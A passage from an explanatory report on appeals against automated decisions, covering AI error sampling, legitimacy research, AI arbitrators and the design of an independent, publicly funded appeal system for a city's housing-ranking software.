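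But a system can underestimate how often it is wrong. Suppose it reports a 2% chance of error for each of 1,000 refusals, but 10% are wrong. The rule sends none of them to the expert, who would have caught 80 of the 100 mistakes. Reviewing all 1,000 would have cost $150,000 and prevented $400,000 of harm. The people wrongly refused get no help, and the low number of escalations makes the system look reliable.

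The remedy is for experts to check a random sample of the refusals that the system rates as safe. If the system's estimate is right, a sample of 200 should contain about three mistakes. If the experts find 16, the true error rate is probably closer to 10%, and the whole group should go to review until someone fixes the estimate.

An acceptable average can hide a problem with a small group. In the London study, images from Siemens machines made up only 0.9% of the AI's training images, although Siemens makes 16% of the machines in the national screening programme. On Siemens images, the proportion of cancers found was 5.7 percentage points lower for the arrangement with AI than for two human readers. This difference could be chance, since there were only 35 such cancers, but a reviewer should sample groups like this separately.

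For the same reason, the system's confidence should never decide whether someone may appeal. Marta knows that the debt is not hers, but a model with the wrong debt on file may still report high confidence. The rule can help an appeal body choose between one reviewer and three, or find cases that nobody has appealed.

The threshold staff choose can matter more than the AI they use. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, found that recalls fell by 20% after a Danish screening programme introduced AI but rose by 13% after a Spanish one did. It concludes that the difference seems to depend on where staff set the threshold and how they settle disagreements.

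### Whose rulings do people accept?

A competent adjudicator may still fail if people do not accept the ruling. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) examined how Facebook users in the United States judged four kinds of decision-maker. Each participant saw posts and a decision about each. The researchers chose the decisions at random but told participants that they came from a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants then answered questions such as whether the process was trustworthy and neutral, and whether it should have the power to make such decisions.

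The researchers expected juries and expert panels to do best, because both seem more independent of the company. Expert panels did beat algorithms and juries, but juries did not do as well as expected. In their comments, participants preferred groups to individuals, and some would accept an algorithm if humans oversaw it.

People thought a process more legitimate when they agreed with its result, and this mattered more than which of the four processes was used. An early survey of Californian patients, which Kelch and Kuhns describe, found the same pattern in medical appeals. Patients' satisfaction depended heavily on whether they got the treatment, and many suspected that insurers were influencing the reviewers.

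The experiment was limited because participants had no real account or hospital bed at stake, and they judged short descriptions of the processes rather than taking part in them. They might think better of a real jury that listened to them for an hour. Still, the result is a reason not to choose an adjudicator by popularity, since the most popular one may simply be the one that rules in people's favour.

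#### A human who will listen

In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake, Miller and Velloso asked participants to choose between reviews of an algorithm's decision that differed in who reviewed it, how they did so and how long it took. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. They thought a human review they could take part in was the fairest.

Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) suggest in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review over Algorithmic Review* that people may prefer human reviewers because humans seem easier to influence. In their online study, participants who wanted more control over their lives preferred human reviewers more strongly.

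A reviewer who is open to persuasion can take account of the court document Marta shows them, but can also be persuaded to give a confident applicant something that a shy one with the same record would not get. An appeal body can keep most of the benefit while limiting this unfairness by letting everyone speak, asking the same questions in similar cases and giving written reasons.

It is less clear whether a human appeal can make up for a fully automated first decision. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) predicts that job applicants will value an appeal more if a human was already involved in the decision, on the theory that a chance to object is worth more when a person with authority can act on it. But it acknowledges that applicants could instead value an appeal most when they have not yet dealt with a human.

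### Could another AI decide?

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private arbitration, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction cases decided on documents alone. Both sides must agree to use it. The software summarises their claims, and they can correct the summary before it drafts a ruling. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft and issues the final award.

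Speed is a strong argument for using such a system more widely. Delay did most of the harm to the Seattle drivers who eventually got their accounts back, and an AI could read the trip records and propose an answer on the day of the appeal. It could also be more consistent. If a single system applied the same criteria to every proton therapy appeal, the choice of reviewer would at least no longer make the difference between a 27% and a 59% chance.

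Unlike construction companies that choose a cheaper procedure, Ruth did not negotiate her insurance policy, so an AI appeal clause in its small print would hardly be a free choice. Consistency can also do harm, as the Dutch childcare cases showed. An AI could repeat a wrong reading of the law much faster than that court did.

#### Two systems with the same mistakes

A second AI is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose an insurer's system and an appeal system each get 10% of cases wrong. Both will be wrong in about 10 cases out of 1,000 if their errors are unrelated, but in 100 if they make exactly the same errors. In that case, the appeal will correct nothing and will appear to confirm the wrong decisions.

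The two systems are likely to make the same errors if they learned from the same records or use the same underlying model. A review firm with no financial connection to Ruth's insurer might still rent its model from the company that supplies the insurer's, without the firm or the insurer knowing. An appeal body should therefore have to disclose which model and version it uses, and who built it. It should also test its system on cases where the insurer's program is known to have failed, because overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will catch those errors.

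Using another vendor's AI to hear the appeal removes the commercial tie, but the two systems may still share some mistakes. If both rely on a record that Ruth's husband is at home, both may send her there, and only someone who asks her will find out that he is dead.

#### What the human is for

*Conceptualising Contestability* warns that people will probably object to review by technology for the same reasons they objected to the first decision, including a lack of dignity and individual attention. These objections would remain even if the AI were more accurate than a human reviewer. But the article points out that existing appeals were designed to catch human errors and may be poorly suited to algorithmic ones.

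AI could sensibly do much of the work on technical facts, such as rerunning the bank's model, comparing Marta with similar applicants and pointing out where a draft ruling conflicts with earlier ones. On questions of professional judgement, it could offer a second opinion for the specialist to read after forming their own. It should not settle disputes about values, because its answer would reflect its developer's choices, in which the people affected had no say.

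Anyone who loses before an AI should be able to take the case to a person with the authority and time to decide it afresh. A human signature on the AI's draft is not enough, because the mammogram study suggests that reviewers who start from the system's answer miss many of its mistakes. The human review has to come before the ruling becomes binding, because US courts can overturn an arbitrator's award only on narrow grounds.

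AI can also help without deciding anything. In a German screening study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the software alerted radiologists when it found something highly suspicious in a mammogram they had judged normal. They saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. A similar program could read the millions of insurance denials that nobody appeals and send the most doubtful ones to an outside doctor. Ruth would then get a second review even if she was too ill to request one.

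## How can an organisation set up an appeal route it does not control?

An organisation can give an outside party control of its appeals through a local law, a contract or an agreement with a regulator. It should do this before the first dispute, when it does not yet know which rules would help it win.

Suppose a city buys software that ranks applicants for emergency housing. The software gives each household a score from 0 to 100, and every morning caseworkers offer the available rooms to the households with the highest scores. One applicant, Leila, has been sleeping in her car with her son since she left hospital. She scores 41, and most rooms go to households that score above 60. The software has counted her six weeks in hospital as stable housing.

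An appeal cannot add rooms, so if Leila moves up the list, someone else moves down. At most, it can make sure the rooms go to the people who should come first under the city's own rules.

### From notice to ruling

Leila should be able to appeal herself or through a relative, a doctor or a shelter worker. She first has to learn that software ranked her, what score it gave her and which facts it used. She has no address, so the city should text her and have a caseworker go through the notice with her. The Iowa Legislature's *External Review*, a set of rules for health insurance appeals, includes a model notice that a city could adapt. The model notice explains both stages of appeal, offers a free copy of the criteria behind the refusal and gives the regulator's phone number. Leila also needs a free adviser who does not work for the city.

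If the city wants to move someone out of a room because their score has fallen, an appeal should suspend the move until the ruling. Leila has no room to keep, and holding one empty for her would shut out another family. The city should pay for a hotel room while her appeal is open.

| Step | Time limit | If someone misses it |
|---|---|---|
| A different caseworker checks the ranking | One day | The case goes outside automatically |
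| The city sends the case record to the adjudicator | One day | Caseworkers rank Leila by hand, without the score |
| The adjudicator rules | 72 hours | The hotel stay continues |
| The city carries out the ruling | One day | A named director explains the delay to the city council |

A ranking that the caseworker upholds should also go to outside review automatically, as upheld refusals do in Medicare. The 72 hours come from the limit for urgent medical reviews in the Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Independent Review Organizations (IROs)*, rules that took effect in 2017. Ordinary reviews take up to 20 days, or 25 if information is missing. A person with somewhere safe to stay could wait that long.

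Washington also lets reviewers overturn a refusal if the insurer withholds medical records, and uphold it if the patient does. A city should be careful about upholding a refusal because the applicant hasn't provided papers, since someone living in a car may have lost them. As with Marta's loan, a default ruling would be the wrong remedy for a lost file, because putting Leila at the top of the list would be unfair to the family below her.

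The adjudicator should decide afresh whether the facts are right and whether the city followed its own priorities. To do that, the adjudicator needs the power to see the whole case record, have the software run again, order a new ranking and extend the hotel stay, but not to rewrite the priorities. If Leila wins, she gets the next suitable room, and nobody who already has a room loses it.

The city should publish the results every quarter, including the number of appeals as well as percentages, the reasons for reversals and the time each stage took. The Oregon Division of Financial Regulation's *IRO decision report* is a similar publication for health insurance, updated quarterly and covering the past four years. Such reporting is unusual. According to Becker's Payer Issues, the study of medical reviews in four states covered only those four because no other state had such data available.

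### What the vendor has to agree to

The city cannot hand over records it has no right to obtain. It needs the purchase contract to grant those rights, and it has the most bargaining power before it signs.

| The vendor agrees to | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|
| Log the data, score and version behind every ranking, and give the city a copy | The city has nothing to send the adjudicator |
| Keep old versions for as long as people can appeal | Nobody can run Leila's case again |
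| Run a case with corrected data within a day | The adjudicator cannot tell whether the mistake changed her rank |
| Let the adjudicator and her adviser inspect the system in confidence | The vendor can refuse by pointing to trade secrets |
| Search past rankings for the same fault and repair it by a fixed date | The city corrects one person at a time |
| Let the city stop using the system without a penalty | Suspending a faulty system may cost more than the city can afford |
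| Allow city staff to report faults and the adjudicator to publish findings | Both risk a claim for breach of confidence |
| Pass these duties on to subcontractors and any new owner | The duties may end when someone buys the vendor |

Some vendors will charge more for these terms, and a small city may not be able to insist on all of them. The city can store the data and scores itself as they pass through its own computers, which covers most of the first term. But it cannot run an old version that the vendor has deleted, so a vendor's refusal to keep old versions is a good reason to buy from someone else.

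### Who should choose the adjudicator?

Some official rules require little independence. In the US children's health insurance programme, a dispute over whether a child qualifies needs only a reviewer who has "not been directly involved" in the matter, according to the eCFR's *Program specific review process*. That reviewer could be a close colleague of the person who made the decision. External review must be available for disputes over a child's treatment.

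Even external reviewers may depend on the organisation for work. KFF's *Consumer Appeal Rights in Private Health Coverage* explains that health plans hire the reviewers in some American schemes, while under state laws a public agency contracts with them.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation selects | It can find the right expertise quickly | Adjudicators who want more work have a reason to please it |
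| Rotation through a list | Nobody can pick a favourite | The organisation may know whose turn is next |
| Random assignment | Nobody can predict who will hear a case | The result may depend on the draw |
| Appointment by a regulator | The organisation has no say in who serves | The regulator may be too close to the organisation |

A city can combine these methods, because choosing the panel's members is separate from assigning cases to them. In Iowa the insurance commissioner approves the review firms and assigns cases to them in turn. In Washington the insurer assigns the cases, but it must follow the commissioner's rotating list and may skip a firm only for a conflict of interest. The Indiana Department of Insurance's *IRO Rotation Assignment List* (2025) states that the sequence does not restart each January, which stops the firms at the top of the list from getting extra cases.

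If reviewers take cases in rotation and the organisation controls when each case goes out, it can influence who reviews which case. An insurer that knows a generous reviewer is next could send a low-cost case first and hold back an expensive one. Assigning reviewers at random prevents this because the insurer can't predict who will get the next case.

### Do adjudicators favour repeat customers?

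Many American employers require workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator. A large employer may go through arbitration dozens of times, while most workers do so once, so an arbitrator who wants more work has a reason to keep the employer happy.

The results of employment arbitration look suspicious because employees do worse against employers that use it repeatedly. *Employment Arbitration* (Amsler, 1997) examined 270 awards and found that employees won 71% of cases against employers that appeared once, but 16% against those that appeared repeatedly. *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Colvin, 2011) found that employees won 12% of cases when the arbitrator had handled more than one case with the same employer, and 23% of other cases. *Individual Employment Rights Arbitration in the United States* (Colvin and Gough, 2015) found both patterns again in 2,802 awards.

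But large employers also have experienced lawyers, and their internal complaint procedures may settle the strongest claims before they reach an arbitrator. A company that arbitrates often is also more likely to meet the same arbitrator twice. When other researchers separated the employers that arbitrated most often from the rest in a sample of 928 awards, those employers still won more often, but meeting the same arbitrator again no longer had an effect. These studies establish that frequent users have an advantage, but not that arbitrators trade rulings for work.

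#### Choosing from a random list

Disputes between investors and American brokerage firms provide stronger evidence. The industry's regulator draws up a random list of arbitrators, and each side strikes out some of the names. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) examined about 5,000 disputes from 1998 to 2019 and found that arbitrators who tended to favour the industry were 50% more likely to be chosen from the list than those who tended to favour consumers. Because the lists were random, the difference had to arise when the parties struck names, since most consumers, unlike the firms, did not know whom to strike.

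For example, a hypothetical list might have five arbitrators who would award an investor 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of the claim, with each side striking two of them.

- If both sides know this, the firm strikes the two most generous and the investor strikes the two least generous. The arbitrator who awards 40% hears the case.
- If only the firm knows, it still strikes the two most generous. The investor strikes two of the other three at random, and the average award falls to 30%.

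The arbitrators will notice who gets work. Those who award 50% or 60% never get any, so they have a reason to award less, and eventually the whole list favours the firms. An investor who then hires an expert lawyer still has to choose from that list.

Egan and colleagues estimate that choosing arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average award by $60,000, or 8% of the amount claimed. About 60% of the gain would come from ending the firms' advantage in striking names, and the rest from a less biased pool. The estimates come from a model of one industry and depend on its assumptions about what arbitrators want, but the reasoning fits the city well. Within a year, the city's lawyers would know how each adjudicator tends to rule, which Leila would never have the chance to learn. Giving both sides an equal right to strike names would therefore favour the city, even though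 it would look fair.

#### Medical review firms

Evidence on medical review firms is harder to interpret. The No Surprises Act, a US law that protects patients from unexpected bills, sends each payment dispute between an insurer and a doctor outside its network to one of 13 certified firms. These include C2C, which reviews Medicare refusals like Ruth's, and its predecessor Maximus. The side that starts the dispute, nearly always the doctor's, proposes a firm. If the other side does not answer, that firm gets the case. If each side rejects the other's proposal, the government assigns a firm at random.

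Valtadoros (2026), in *No Surprises Act arbitrators vary in provider win rates and payments*, obtained records of 677,137 disputes from 2023. Doctors won 45% of the time at one arbitration firm, Keystone, and 93% at another, EdiPhy. The records give mixed evidence on whether firms favour the insurers that propose them. Keystone received 62% of its cases because an insurer proposed it and the doctor's side did not reply. C2C received 21% of its cases this way, more than most firms, yet it awarded the highest payments of all. Different firms may also have received different kinds of disputes, so the figures cannot prove bias in either direction.

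The differences between firms remained wide among randomly assigned cases. A random draw prevents anyone from choosing a favourable adjudicator, but a city also needs common standards and regular comparisons of its adjudicators' rulings. It should also publish its draws, because the number of randomly assigned cases per firm ranged from 22 to 22,175, which a simple lottery would not produce. Some firms may have lacked capacity, but the records do not show whether they did.

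None of these disputes was between a patient and an insurer. State reviewers overturn nearly half of the refusals that patients bring, which suggests that insurers do not control them. But most of these reviewers work under state schemes, so their record is weak evidence of how reviewers hired directly by a health plan would decide.

### When the complainant brings the business

An adjudicator can also gain by favouring the people who file cases. The government expected about 20,000 disputes a year under the No Surprises Act and has received more than 1.9 million in total. *Arbitration and Negotiated Prices* (Chartock and Whaley, 2025) analysed 560,476 decisions and found that doctors and hospitals won 84% of them. An arbitration firm earns roughly $240 to $840 for each single dispute, and doctors start nearly all of them, so rulings in their favour may attract more business.

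Chartock and Whaley put this into a formula. Let x be the award an arbitrator thinks is right, f the fee per case, and k the number of extra cases that each additional dollar of generosity attracts. The arbitrator gives weight α, between 0 and 1, to getting the answer right, and the rest to income. The award that suits the arbitrator best is

**x + (1 − α) × f × k ÷ 2α**

An arbitrator with α at 0.8 adds one eighth of f × k to the right award, and one with α at 0.5 adds half of f × k. If pay does not depend on the number of cases, f is zero and the arbitrator adds nothing.

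The data fit this explanation but do not prove it. Insurers often made offers of zero, which are easy to reject, and doctors submitted much more paperwork. At HCA, a large hospital chain that does little of this kind of business, the win rate was close to 50%. Two firms that had worked under a more generous New York law sided with doctors 96% of the time, perhaps out of habit.

The EU's system for social media disputes carries a similar risk, because users can choose a body that tends to rule for them. The city can avoid this by not letting applicants choose and not paying per case.

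### How should the city pay?

| Source of money | Who gains from more appeals? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A fee for each case | The adjudicator | Rulings that favour whoever brings the cases |
| A levy on every organisation that uses such software | Nobody | The payers may lobby for a smaller levy |
| A trust | Nobody | The money runs out and the donor decides whether to renew it |

The one merit of fees is that an organisation paying for every dispute has a reason to make fewer mistakes. The city can keep that incentive by paying a charge into a general public fund for each ruling it loses. If the charge went to the adjudicators, they would earn more by ruling against the city.

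Washington caps fees at $700 for an ordinary medical review and $1,100 for one with several reviewers. Iowa requires only that fees be reasonable, and its commissioner settles disputes about them. A cap limits what the organisation pays, but the reviewing firm's income still depends on how many reviews it handles.

Higher pay would not make arbitrators less biased towards the firms that choose them. According to Egan and colleagues, doubling arbitrators' pay would lower the average investor's award by $45,000, because arbitrators would compete harder to please those firms. A flat wage could reduce the bias.

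The best arrangement for the housing scheme is therefore a salaried panel. A state ombudsman would appoint its members for a single fixed term, so that nobody rules with reappointment in mind. A computer would assign cases at random. The money would come from a levy set several years ahead and based on how many people each city's software ranks. Because the law would require the levy, it would be harder for one payer to withdraw funding than under a trust like the one that funds Meta's Oversight Board.

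#### Conflicts of interest

Rules for medical review firms are a good starting point for a conflict-of-interest policy. The Iowa Legislature's *Minimum qualifications for independent review organizations* bars a firm from owning, controlling or belonging to a health plan. It also bars trade associations of insurers or doctors from owning a firm. Neither the firm nor its reviewer may have a material conflict of interest with the insurer, the patient, the doctor or the maker of the drug in dispute.

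Washington defines a material financial tie as one that provides more than 5% of annual income. A reviewer who earns $200,000 could therefore receive up to $10,000 a year from the insurer without having a material tie. But a reviewer who sits on one of the insurer's standing committees has a conflict however little the role pays. Both sides can waive a reviewer's conflict in writing, but only if no other suitable expert is available.

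The city should treat its software vendor, and the company that supplies the vendor's underlying model, as these rules treat a drug maker. It should also exclude anyone who works for a rival vendor, because they might profit from a finding that the system is faulty. Washington does not count payment for assigned reviews as a conflict, so a firm could earn most of its income from reviewing one insurer's refusals and still pass the 5% test. The city has to rotate reviewers or assign them at random to deal with that risk.

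### Binding and advisory rulings

A health plan that loses an independent medical review in the four states above must pay for the care. An advisory ruling takes effect only if the organisation chooses to follow it. Universities in England almost always accept their adjudicator's recommendations, while Meta rarely follows those of outside dispute bodies. Advisory rulings may be enough where ignoring one would embarrass the organisation, but few people would hear about it if a city ignored Leila's ruling.

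The city should pass a local law that makes rulings on individual cases binding and lets applicants enforce them in court. A promise in a policy document is weaker because officials can change it quietly. Some public bodies may lack the legal power to let someone else make the final decision. They could instead promise either to comply with each ruling within a day or to have the housing director publish signed reasons for refusing.

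The adjudicator's recommendations about the city's priorities should stay advisory. The adjudicator can rule that Leila's hospital stay did not count as housing, because the city's own rules define housing. But elected councillors should decide whether illness counts for more than having children, and they should have to respond publicly to the adjudicator's recommendation.

### Correcting everyone's case

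A binding ruling may still help only one person, as the Robodebt rulings did. Goldin's *External Review Process Options for Self-Funded Health Insurance Plans* describes the same weakness in American laws on managed care. Insurers reviewed each refusal as a separate case with no effect on the next, which made it hard for patients to change the system. Abiri argues that remedies should correct both outcomes and rules.

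The adjudicator should therefore record the cause of every error. A faulty rule caused Leila's error, so it probably affected other people too. Within a week, the city and the vendor would have to search for everyone whose record includes a hospital stay. Suppose they find 140 people, and the corrected rule raises 90 of their scores, 22 of them to above 60. Caseworkers would move those 22 up the list at once and try to trace anyone who had given up and left it. The adjudicator, not the city, should decide when the search is complete.

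The city might try to avoid this by giving Leila a room before the ruling. Washington lets an insurer reverse its refusal during a review, which is sensible because the patient gets care sooner. But a concession should end only the applicant's own dispute, and the adjudicator should still be able to rule on the cause.

#### When to switch the system off

If the adjudicator finds that a rule is faulty, the city should stop using it immediately. For less obvious faults, the city should set a numerical threshold before it starts using the software. Suppose it accepts that 2% of rankings will contain a serious error. Every quarter, the adjudicator's staff check 200 randomly chosen rankings that nobody appealed, and the city suspends the software if they find ten or more serious errors.

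At a true error rate of 2%, the sample would contain four errors on average, and the check would trigger a suspension by chance less than 1% of the time. At 8%, it would do so about 96% of the time. A lower threshold would catch smaller problems but cause more false alarms. During a suspension, caseworkers would rank people by hand under the same published priorities, so the city has to keep enough staff who know how to do this.

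One senior official should be responsible for answering. Iowa requires each insurer to give its regulator the name and phone number of a contact person for external reviews, who must be available during office hours. The city's housing director should appear at a public council meeting within 30 days of any suspension and explain what went wrong, how many people it affected and when the repair will be ready. The director should not be able to send the vendor instead.

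### Staff who think the system is wrong

A caseworker may notice a fault long before anyone appeals. Suppose Omar, who interviews applicants, sees that people leaving hospital keep getting low scores. He tells his manager, who chose the software and has told the council that it works well. The manager may be honest and still find reasons to wait for more evidence.

Omar should be able to report the pattern to the adjudicator's office without going through the manager. He should include case numbers and get a written answer within five working days. The office should be able to open an inquiry without waiting for an applicant to complain. Meanwhile, Omar should be free to override a score he believes is wrong, as long as he records why and a second caseworker agrees.

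The city must also ban retaliation, as the EU's Platform Work Directive does for people who override automated decisions about workers. In a small team, colleagues may easily guess who made a report, so a formal ban will not reassure everyone. It helps to send reports to someone outside the department and to count them in the quarterly figures. If staff report nothing for a year, the city should ask them why.

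Adjudicators need similar protection. Washington's review firms must promptly tell the commissioner about any attempt to interfere, including by a state agency, and may not reveal who reviewed a case. Secrecy protects a reviewer from pressure, but it makes it harder for the applicant to spot an undisclosed conflict of interest. Publishing names and declarations of interest would be better for a small permanent panel.

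### What would it cost for 10,000 decisions?

Suppose the software ranks 10,000 households a year and 1,000 of them ask for a review. The internal check settles half of these cases within a day, and the other 500 go to external review, which takes three more days. Every household that asks for a review needs somewhere to sleep until its case is settled.

| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
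| Internal check | 1,000 at $60 | $60,000 |
| Independent advice | 1,000 at $150 | $150,000 |
| Outside ruling | 500 at $900 | $450,000 |
| Hotel rooms | 2,500 nights at $120 | $300,000 |
| Random checks | 800 at $60 | $48,000 |
| Records, vendor support and reports | Fixed | $120,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,128,000** |

This comes to about $113 per household ranked. The $900 combines Washington's cap for an ordinary medical review with its $200 surcharge for urgency, and is a rough guide even if the panel is on salary. The other figures are assumptions, and the number of requests affects the total most. The total would be $456,000 with 300 requests and almost $2.6 million with 2,500.

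If adjudicators reverse 40% of the cases they hear, the two stages together would correct 700 rankings at about $1,600 each. The city could instead spend the whole budget on rooms, which would pay for 26 of them all year at $120 a night. But the city has already decided to ration its rooms by need, and with 700 wrong rankings, many rooms would go to the wrong people.

Dropping the hotel rooms would save $300,000, but the city would then pay nothing when it delays, and its delays would put Leila in danger. A better way to save money would be to improve the internal check so that fewer cases need an outside ruling.

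### Delay and gaming

Outside review can be very slow. Valtadoros found that average waits under the No Surprises Act ranged from 47 days at the fastest firm to 300 at the slowest. Letting the parties choose the adjudicator also takes time. *No Surprises Act Arbitrators Vary Significantly In Their Decision Making Patterns*, from the Georgetown Center on Health Insurance Reforms, reports that the law gives them three business days to choose, about as long as Leila's whole outside review should take. The city should assign each case within an hour and keep part-time adjudicators in reserve in case its forecast is as wrong as the government's was.

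Some people will appeal just to get a few nights in a hotel. Four nights cost the city $480, and they still go to someone who applied for emergency housing. The city could refuse a second hotel stay unless the applicant has new evidence. It should not charge a fee, because a fee would deter the poorest applicants first.

People in other fields also fear worthless claims, but careful adjudicators can deal with these by rejecting them. Egan and colleagues estimate that an investor with a weak case can expect to gain only $2,150 from bringing it, before arbitration costs. They also say that making the system friendlier to the industry would discourage people with good cases too. In an early evaluation of independent review in Texas, Consumers Union found that reviewers overturned the worst refusals but also held doctors to a standard that discouraged unnecessary treatment.

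### Who is responsible after the ruling?

Caseworkers might leave mistakes to the adjudicator, and the vendor might blame the city for ignoring a warning. The local law should state that the city remains responsible for every ranking, including those that nobody appeals. The vendor owes the city repairs under the contract. The adjudicator is responsible only for the ruling.

The appointing body should stay out of individual cases for the same reason. In Iowa, review firms send each draft decision to the commissioner, who checks that it contains everything the law requires before the firm can issue it. That may prevent badly written rulings, but it gives a public official a chance to influence them. Washington's arrangement is safer because the commissioner has no part in deciding specific cases but can still investigate a firm afterwards.

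### What smaller organisations can share

A town that ranks 500 households a year would struggle to run this scheme alone. At the same rates, its 50 requests would cost $48,000, and the random checks and fixed costs would add $168,000, bringing the total to $216,000, or $432 per household. If twenty such towns used the same software and shared the cost of the random checks and the fixed costs, each would pay $8,400 towards them, and the total would fall to about $113 per household.

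The towns could share the panel, the advisers, the notice and the contract terms. Twenty buyers have more influence over a vendor than one. Most usefully, they could share rulings. If Leila's appeal exposed a faulty rule in one town, the vendor would have to search the records of all twenty. Towns with different software could still share the panel, but each system would need its own random checks.

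Each town should keep its own named official and its own internal check, because its caseworkers know the applicants. A state ombudsman could appoint the panel for all the towns, or a court or university could if there is no ombudsman. The towns should not run the panel through an association they control. Iowa bars trade associations from owning review firms, and an association of towns would have the same interest in lenient rulings.
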